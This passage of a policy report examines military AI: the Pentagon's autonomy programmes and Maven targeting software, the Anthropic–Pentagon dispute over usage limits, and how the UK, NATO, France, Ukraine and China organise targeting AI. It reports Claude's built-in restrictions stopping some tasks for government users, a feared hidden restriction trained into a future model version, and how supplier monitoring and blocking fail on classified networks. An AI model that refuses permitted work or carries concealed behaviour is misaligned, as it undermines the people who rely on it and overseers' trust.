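The Pentagon has organised its work on autonomous vehicles separately from Maven. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of expendable autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. She wanted them to be "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but experts expected faster machines and large swarms to push people into supervisory roles. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon under its directive.

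Funding for autonomy has since grown. The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in 2026, according to Lugo and Davis's *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). The second figure also covers drones and uncrewed vessels, so comparing the two does not show how much AI funding grew.

Three years after Replicator, the drone programmes were still scattered across the services. Hegseth has responded with two new bodies. In mid-2026 he ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

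A combatant command normally directs operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, and relies on the services for people and equipment. This one would also have "service-like authorities", so it could presumably buy some of its own drones and shape the careers of the people who operate them. Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team designing the command. He and his deputy, Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth.

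*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from the Pentagon's memo of 30 November.

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services what robotics careers to create |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's buying and other powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
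| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The schedule depends partly on Congress, which must pass a law to create a new combatant command. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. That might give West's team a working headquarters, but probably not the full independence Hegseth described.

The command's mission statement includes building uncrewed forces at scale, adapting quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Neither the statement nor Directive 3000.09, which will apply to the command's weapons, limits how many drones one operator may supervise. The command's staff will have to decide, and the goal of fielding many cheap drones gives them a strong reason to choose a high number.

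### Connecting the services

Feinberg's case for Maven rests on a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which the Pentagon has worked on since 2019. It is meant to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service and of close allies, so that an Air Force drone could find a launcher and an Army battery could attack it without anyone retyping the coordinates.

CSIS reports that in April 2025 GAO found the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The services were duplicating each other's work, rules on data were too restrictive, and teams often did not know what others had learned from experiments.

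CSIS gives no direct reply from the Pentagon, but Feinberg's memo, eleven months later, can serve as a partial answer. In it, he told Michael to write a plan to speed up the work and to consider appointing one manager for the whole department, with "clear accountability for results". The plan would also cover whether to move Maven Smart System into that manager's office, so its place in the CDAO may be temporary. A single manager could stop some of the duplication, but even with a common screen, the services' teams would still need to agree on what counts as progress.

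### Buying software that recommends targets

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules from 2020 that lets programmes release software in small, frequent updates. NGA Maven uses this pathway. Lugo and Davis, two researchers at Purdue University, asked whether these rules give a programme office enough guidance to buy AI.

They devised a hypothetical programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they devised an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the planning phase and recorded whether official documents gave explicit, partial or no guidance on five subjects, including human oversight. The comparison helps to separate problems specific to AI from general gaps in the rules.

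The pathway handled frequent updates and general cybersecurity well but was weaker on the origin of training data and on when to retrain a model whose performance has declined. A programme must write strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support, among other things, but the core rules do not require a separate document on human oversight. The oversight controls are spread across supplementary documents, some of them only advisory, so each office has to find and interpret them.

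The planning phase is the easiest time to decide who will review the software's recommendations, what that person will see and how many they can handle in an hour. If nobody has to write these decisions down, the developers may make them by accident when they design the screen.

The study examines written rules applied to an imaginary programme, so it does not show that any real office neglected oversight. Its coding of the documents also relied on judgment. The study notes that the Pentagon buys some AI, including large amounts of Palantir software, through licences and platform contracts instead. Its findings therefore apply more clearly to NGA's models than to Maven Smart System, whose purchases Feinberg moved to the Army agreement.

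The Pentagon could fairly answer that guidance on oversight exists, and Lugo and Davis agree that the pathway is a workable foundation. They recommend creating a special route for AI within it and adding the missing questions to documents that programmes already have to write. This would add some paperwork at the start of a programme, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive the requirement unless Congress put it into law.

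## Suppliers and the conditions they set on military use

Private companies build most of the Pentagon's targeting software, and some try to limit how the Pentagon uses their products. A company can refuse the work, or sell its product under a contract that forbids certain uses. It can train a model to decline some requests and add software that blocks them. It can also stop supplying a product it has already sold.

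Most of these methods become less effective once a model runs on a classified network, which the supplier cannot access from outside. The fullest public account of this is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon. The account concerns Anthropic's language model, Claude.

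| Method | On an ordinary commercial service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the work | Works unless the customer finds another supplier | The same |
| Contract terms | The supplier can watch for breaches | The terms still bind the customer, but the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model |
| Training the model to decline | The model may refuse a request | The same, until the customer replaces the model |
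| Monitoring and blocking | The supplier can detect a forbidden use and interrupt it | Claude's government version records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot block anything |
| Withdrawing service | The supplier can cut off access | The supplier can withhold new versions but cannot switch off the installed one |

If a contract forbids the use of a language model in autonomous weapons, but staff use the model to pick missile launchers for a drone that attacks without anyone's approval, the supplier would probably never find out. A refusal trained into the model might stop them, but it would be imprecise because the model has only the text it receives. A request to rank ten launchers can look the same whether the list goes to an officer or straight to the drone.

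### Google's withdrawal from Maven

Google supplied Project Maven with software for detecting objects in drone video. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare.

Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees had already replied in their letter that once the military had the technology, it could easily be used to help with those tasks. They were right about where Maven was heading, since Drew Cukor had always meant it to help find targets.

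In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later the company published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google dropped those promises in February 2025. Two of its senior executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

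Maven continued after the supplier withdrew. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since, according to CSIS. The supplier's employees did keep their company out of this work for several years, which was part of what they had asked for.

### Palantir as the middleman

In Maven, Palantir mainly combines other organisations' data and models in one system. Other companies make the large language models in Maven Smart System, and Palantir's software connects to them. Commercial customers can choose a model from a catalogue, but the choice on classified networks has been much narrower.

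Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Claude then powered Maven's language functions. Anthropic's conditions reached the Pentagon partly through another company, because Palantir and similar partners had to agree to the usage policy. The partnership also put Anthropic another step away from the officers using its model.

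### What Anthropic wanted to exclude

Before 2026 the Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

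Neither prohibition seems to cover Maven's normal use. If an officer asks Claude to compare reports on a suspected launcher and then orders a strike, a person has made the decision. The dispute was therefore more about possible future uses than about the targeting software already in service, which would have changed little even if Anthropic had won completely.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

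In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

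Two incidents made Michael more suspicious. According to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Then, after the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

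On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential.

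Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

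The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's income than losing its Pentagon contract would have. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

### Two courts, two answers

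Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to pause the designation under the second law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to hear the case quickly. After that ruling, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon and its contractors could not use Claude for defence work, but other agencies could still use it, as could contractors for non-defence work.

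The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk under the law in question? | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
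| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The first two rows are consistent because the laws use different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The other two rows conflict on largely the same events.

Lin had good evidence for her view of the motive. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press, and the Pentagon raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute had become public. The D.C. Circuit also had a reasonable point, since Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term.

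Between the two rulings, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law was still in force at the time.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. As far as is publicly known, the court had not decided by early December 2026, so the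 Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that an AI company's executives should not decide how the military uses AI, because nobody elected them, whereas voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws and officers answer to both. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In Thayer's view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a company that supplies something the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

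If a commander had to telephone a company for an exception while missiles were approaching, the answer could come too late. Suppliers might also set different limits, and staff at a headquarters using several models would have to remember which limits applied to each.

But this argument does not by itself justify the designation, because the Pentagon could have kept its authority by buying from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

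To justify the designation, the government needed its second argument, that Anthropic could alter Claude. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour mid-operation. The evidence did not support this claim. An installed model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

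A more plausible worry is that Anthropic could train a hidden restriction into the next version before delivering it, and Lawfare reports that the government was concerned about this. The D.C. Circuit found the concern persuasive because the Pentagon will want new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one case, in which a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

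The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, which should catch a model that often refuses to discuss targets. The tests could easily miss a restriction that applies only in rare circumstances. However, every supplier of language models trains new versions and could hide something in one. Anthropic differed in that it had openly said which uses it opposed. A rule that penalises this gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their limits, which would make hidden restrictions more likely.

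Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at people who subvert products by deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her, arguing that the ruling wrongly treats open licensing terms as sabotage. CCIA is a technology industry association whose members have an interest in the outcome, and it supported Anthropic in court.

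Congress could address the security worry more directly. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to disclose their security measures and who has access to their models' training and weights, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the companies would also have to report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it serious. The bill would not reveal a restriction that a company deliberately concealed, but it would make lying to the Pentagon riskier.

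### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument is that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A supplier does know things about its model that a customer does not. If no person checks a launcher identified as a target, a detail the model invented could lead to someone's death.

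The Pentagon tests weapons, and its directive on autonomy requires senior officials to review autonomous ones. These are reasonable safeguards if the tests are good. But the Pentagon has cut its operational test office and can rewrite the directive by itself, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" could come to permit more without a vote in Congress. Limits written into a contract are harder to change because the supplier has to agree.

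The reliability argument would no longer support a ban if later models performed better than people in realistic tests. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and better test results would not settle that part of the disagreement.

The second argument is that the law has fallen behind. Anthropic made this point mainly about surveillance. The government can lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, but for a long time most people's privacy was protected because combining those records took so much work. A model could do this for millions of people at little cost. Congress is the proper body to close such a gap, as the government would no doubt say, but a company that expects harm in the meantime has a reason not to take part.

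### What the other companies accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Vincent reports that all eight agreed to provide their technology "for lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

| Company | Broad term | What is known of further limits |
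|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" | Wanted two prohibitions |
| OpenAI | "Lawful operational use" | A "safety layer" reportedly agreed in February |
| Google | "Lawful operational use" | Dropped its own pledge against weapons work in 2025 |
| SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | Little is public |

The shared phrase permits any use that the law allows, but the contracts may differ in their details. OpenAI, which already had a Pentagon contract, announced a new deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. Whether the criticism is fair depends on who controls the layer, whether it can block a request, and whether it still works on a network that OpenAI cannot see.

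Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike the Google employees of 2018, they did not get the work stopped.

### Depending on one supplier

Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for language models on classified networks. He said it could not quickly bring another into use because connecting a model to those networks takes a lot of work. The department did have many other suppliers to choose from, as Hegseth told Amodei, but they were not yet ready to replace Claude in Maven.

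The May agreements reduce that dependence, though some of the eight companies, such as Oracle, mainly supply computing rather than leading models. CSIS could not establish which of the new models would run in Maven Smart System. Palantir says its software can work with any of them, but a replacement still needs testing. It may misread different reports or refuse different requests than Claude does, and officers who have learned when to doubt Claude would have to learn when to doubt the new model.

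Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining power. When Google left Maven, Palantir took over, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, competitors accepted them. A company can therefore refuse to take part in a use it opposes, but it can rarely prevent that use unless its competitors also refuse or the customer cannot manage without it.

Palantir is closer to being indispensable now that Maven Smart System is a permanent programme. Palantir showed in March 2026 that outside companies' detections could feed into Maven, so the Pentagon can replace individual models without replacing the whole system. But the target board, the map and the path to a strike order would still be Palantir's. To leave Palantir, the Pentagon would need its data and targeting records in a format that another company's software could read, and staff who had practised working without Maven.

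## How the UK, NATO, France, Ukraine and China organise military AI

Palantir also supplies NATO, which bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025. France develops more of its military AI inside its defence ministry, Britain wants to connect the systems its armed services already have, and Ukraine has built its tools while fighting a war. China publishes a lot about how AI will change warfare but very little about what its units use.

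| | Owner | Who pays | Who builds | How tools reach units | Stated role for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Digital Targeting Web | Ministry of Defence | The defence budget, more than £1 billion promised | Many companies, alongside existing service projects | Through army, navy and air force projects | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO: its Maven Smart System | Allied Command Operations | The member states, through NATO | Palantir, with a small NATO team | One headquarters at a time | Each member keeps its own rules |
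| France: AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency | The armed forces minister | The defence budget, about €2 billion to 2030 | Agency staff, Mistral AI and defence companies | Joint development with the services | The commander remains responsible |
| Ukraine: Delta | Ministry of Defence | The state, with foreign help | Ministry teams and Ukrainian companies | Through software that units already use in combat | The operator decides |
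| China | People's Liberation Army | The defence budget | State companies, universities and private firms | Largely unknown | "Under human control" |

The table shows what governments have announced. Evidence that troops use the tools is strong for Ukraine, moderate for NATO and very thin for China.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain, like the Pentagon, began with a central office. Its 2022 Defence AI Strategy tasked the new Defence AI Centre with spreading expertise and shared tools, while the armed services kept their own projects.

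In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI across defence, so it covers software that runs on a headquarters server and ranks launchers, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not seem to cover. Major parts of the ministry must also name a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI. Little is public about how often these officers have delayed or stopped a system.

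In May 2025 the ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web, a more specific attempt to change how British forces fight. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example. A ground radar picks up a suspected tank, and the software alerts the commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the software matches the tank to the best weapon within reach.

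This closely resembles the workflow in Maven Smart System, but Britain is trying to connect many systems, including the army's Project Asgard, the navy's Maritime Fighting Web and the air force's Nexus, instead of putting everyone on one product. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command leads the work with the UK Ministry of Defence's procurement group. The ministry's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets companies six challenges, such as making decisions faster and supplying the web to troops at the front.

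The UK government promised a first version of its targeting web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. In a written answer to Parliament, published in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the first version would digitise selected targeting processes. The ministry has refused to give a date for "full" delivery because targeting will have to keep changing.

That is reasonable for software, but it makes failure hard to recognise. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, raised this problem. Progress is hard to judge without measurable objectives, and officials had described their aim only as more "scale, pace and precision" by 2030.

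RUSI's latest assessment, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026), is more favourable. It finds significant progress in technical integration and "strong foundations", but also gaps in carrying out the plan. It recommends giving the web's leaders more authority and resources, publishing the technical standards, and testing the connections at realistic scale. Publishing the standards seems especially urgent, since a company cannot reliably build a compatible sensor without seeing them.

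The shared digital infrastructure beneath the web has run behind schedule, and funding depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which was late and came out in summer 2026. That summer Britain also replaced its defence secretary twice and its prime minister once, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts. Such changes could hurt an initiative that needs senior backing to make the services cooperate, although Project Maven survived the departure of its first sponsor.

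The clearest evidence of a working tool is Asgard, which the British Army took to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 as a prototype. Army Technology reported that the army would test it at corps level in spring 2026. The army has also given 26 companies contracts to develop software for the "Decide" part of targeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. Such exercises and contracts show that the army is serious, but not how accurately the software identifies targets.

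POST describes British policy as "meaningful human control", while the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's wording is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, calls the ministry's phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is slightly overstated, because JSP 936 adds named officers and duties, but the phrase alone does not specify how long an officer should spend on each target.

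*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) criticises the web's own team for one of its principles on legal and ethical safeguards. According to the UK Defence Journal's summary, the objection is that such checks cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. Software can shorten an individual check, for instance by showing the no-strike list on the map. But a lawyer who needs ten minutes to consider a strike will still need most of that time, and a team that expects safeguards to save time may remove those that do not.

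### One NATO system and 32 sets of rules

NATO bought its version of Maven Smart System in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO did not disclose the price. Task Force Maven, the team that introduces the software, has eight people and is led by two US Army officers, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

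Colonel Arnel David, one of the team's leaders, wrote that NATO had built more than 50 applications into the system during 2025, as Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Janes reported that by March 2026 the headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the software and the one at Norfolk, Virginia, was about to get it.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and a separate board had cleared it for NATO's classified network. Some reports dropped the word "technical", which overstated the milestone, because NATO still had to extend the software to all the subordinate headquarters.

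The tests NATO has described also have little to do with identifying targets. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, staff used the software to automate the exercise's script and the simulated enemy's responses, which can save planners a lot of work but doesn't show that the software can distinguish a launcher from a fuel lorry.

David describes the system as "NATO sovereign-owned", with NATO's data on NATO's servers. It can run models from several companies, including Mistral AI of France and Meta of the United States. Hosting the system protects NATO from a supplier cutting off access overnight, but NATO would still depend on Palantir for major changes to the software.

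Allies that use the same software still follow different rules. Members recorded reservations even to NATO's targeting manual, and they have signed different treaties. If the software ranked an American battery with cluster munitions as the best option against a launcher, an American officer could choose it. But a British officer who specifically asked for those munitions might break the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Britain has joined and the United States has not.

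In earlier coalition air campaigns, many countries appointed a "red card holder", an officer who could keep that country's aircraft out of strikes its rules forbade. A shared target board needs a similar safeguard. A strike by one country needs only one approval, but if a Dutch drone tracks a launcher for a German aircraft, both governments' rules apply. It is unclear whether NATO's board records a separate validation for each country.

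Differences in intelligence sharing may be harder to handle. NATO's system follows two alliance standards for attaching confidentiality labels to data, so that software can show a report only to people allowed to read it. As a result, two officers looking at the same target may see different evidence. If one ally has a report showing that a supposed launcher is a fuel lorry but cannot share that report, an officer from another country could approve the strike in good faith, even with the software working as intended.

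### France's ministry builds its own

France created AMIAD, its ministerial agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024. The agency answers directly to the armed forces minister, and its job is to turn experiments into tools troops can use. Its first director, Bertrand Rondepierre, came from Google DeepMind. He told a parliamentary committee that about 400 AI uses were already under way when he arrived (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

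Rondepierre wanted to bring back technical skills that the ministry had outsourced for decades. About three-quarters of the agency's recruits were to be technical staff. The agency had 105 people in January 2025, about twice as many as it had inherited, and aimed for 300 by the end of 2026.

He also wanted about 30 of the 300 to be soldiers, posted for two to three years. Most would have operational experience, and they would later take their knowledge of AI into command posts. This looks better than the arrangement at the Pentagon's JAIC, where many of the first officers stayed only six months.

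AMIAD builds some tools itself, commissions others and develops some jointly. Rondepierre said he had no reason to use his own engineers if a company could deliver at the right standard, price and time. In December 2025 the ministry gave Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement, which the agency manages, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

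France takes this approach mainly to keep national control. Rondepierre wanted the ministry to be able to continue on its own if foreign companies stopped releasing their models, and to know what any outside model it used contained. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a year later made this look prudent, since even the United States found it could not quickly replace a supplier.

But France's control is incomplete. It ordered its military supercomputer, Asgard (unrelated to the British project of the same name), from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange. Rondepierre also admitted that the ministry had to buy Nvidia's processors because the company had a near-monopoly. In June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, put the aim more modestly, saying that France should control "the dependencies to which it consents", according to the Ministère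 des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

On the same day, Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest. Under European law this allows exceptional purchasing procedures, and Vautrin said it could cut some delays from months to weeks.

AMIAD controls only part of French defence AI spending. The ministry left many AI programmes, including a combat drone, with the traditional procurement agency, and Rondepierre said his team sometimes met reluctance there. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives the agency's budget as €300 million, compared with about €2 billion for all defence AI to 2030. French secrecy rules are another obstacle. Rondepierre said they still reflected an era of paper documents in safes, whereas AI needs to combine intelligence, tactical and supply data with different classifications.

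By early 2025 the agency had delivered a chatbot for the ministry and contributed to a gun that helps its user aim at drones. Both are useful, but they are little evidence of France's ability to identify targets with AI in a war.

Rondepierre told the committee that the commander remains responsible, either by approving each shot or by setting the conditions for firing in advance when jamming might cut the link to a drone. Setting conditions in advance has the same strengths and weaknesses as Kate Devitt's advance directives for autonomous weapons. Rondepierre also said that people could not keep up if the time for each decision shrank towards zero, but he regarded shortening that time as a choice for designers and commanders rather than inevitable.

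### Ukraine's combat software and the trade in data

Volunteers started Ukraine's Delta system, which now belongs to the defence ministry. It shows battlefield data from many units on a shared map, and one of its modules plans and directs fire. POST reports that, according to Ukraine's digital ministry, Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Delta has more extensive evidence of combat use than any other system in this comparison, although the strike figure comes from the government that runs it.

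Delta's video tool, Vezha, marks possible targets in live drone footage. *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet close to the Ukrainian government, says Vezha covers about 50,000 video streams and helps detect thousands of potential targets a month.

Even 9,000 detections a month would account for less than five days of strikes at Delta's peak of 2,000 a day. The two figures may count different things, and neither includes false alarms, but they suggest that people still found most of the targets.

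The war also gives Ukraine's developers millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, which would be hard to buy elsewhere. The frames show real vehicles under nets, in smoke and trying to escape. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the models that detect ground and air targets in Delta are already trained on this material, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026).

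In March 2026 Fedorov offered allies access to the data. A foreign developer sends its training code to a secure platform at the Ukrainian ministry. The platform trains the model on the footage, which the developer cannot copy. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that this gives Kyiv lasting influence, because partners have to maintain the relationship to keep training on fresh footage. They accept that the data loses value as the war changes and that artificial training data is improving.

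Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs data on 24 August 2026. In return, it offered Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The first pilot project close to deployment uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to protect British bases from protesters and spies, and does not involve striking targets. A defence source later said that Britain was also considering using the data for target identification, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

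British developers should be careful with this data. The UK government lists tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones among the objects in it. If the footage contains far fewer civilian lorries and farm vehicles, a model trained on it may distinguish types of tank well but struggle to recognise civilian vehicles, which nobody should attack. Developers who cannot take the images away may also find it harder to work out why the model fails. Images from Ukrainian fields might also prepare a model badly for a desert or a city, as Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines showed.

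Ukrainian officials say that the AI recommends a target and the operator decides. But electronic jamming pushes them to rely less on the operator. Ukraine and Russia are both developing drones that can recognise and follow a target after losing the radio link to their pilot, and Fedorov has said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone counts as autonomous only if it also chooses the target itself.

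### What is known of China

China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers often describe people setting the aims while machines search, calculate and propose options. These writings are about future war and do not show that a Chinese brigade can carry out a strike this way.

China's diplomatic position on human control is narrower than its general statements suggest. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it defined the weapons of concern by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn by themselves. A drone that hunted launchers without human approval would fall outside that definition if a person could still stop it.

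Purchasing records are better evidence of China's military AI programme than doctrine is. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET examined 343 AI equipment contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and automatic target recognition, and many of the suppliers were private companies outside the traditional defence industry. So China was buying the components of a system like Maven by 2020. But the records are old, they leave out secret purchases, and a contract does not show that the product worked or reached a unit.

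China's military press follows Maven closely. In October 2026 Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin wrote about it in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, under the title *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). They present Maven as a permanent part of American command and say it accounts for limits on collateral damage when it selects forces.

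They also warn that accuracy falls noticeably under jamming, in cities and against camouflage and decoys, and that storing so much secret data in one place is a security risk. They add that too much information could overload commanders, and that allies' data laws make sharing across borders fragile.

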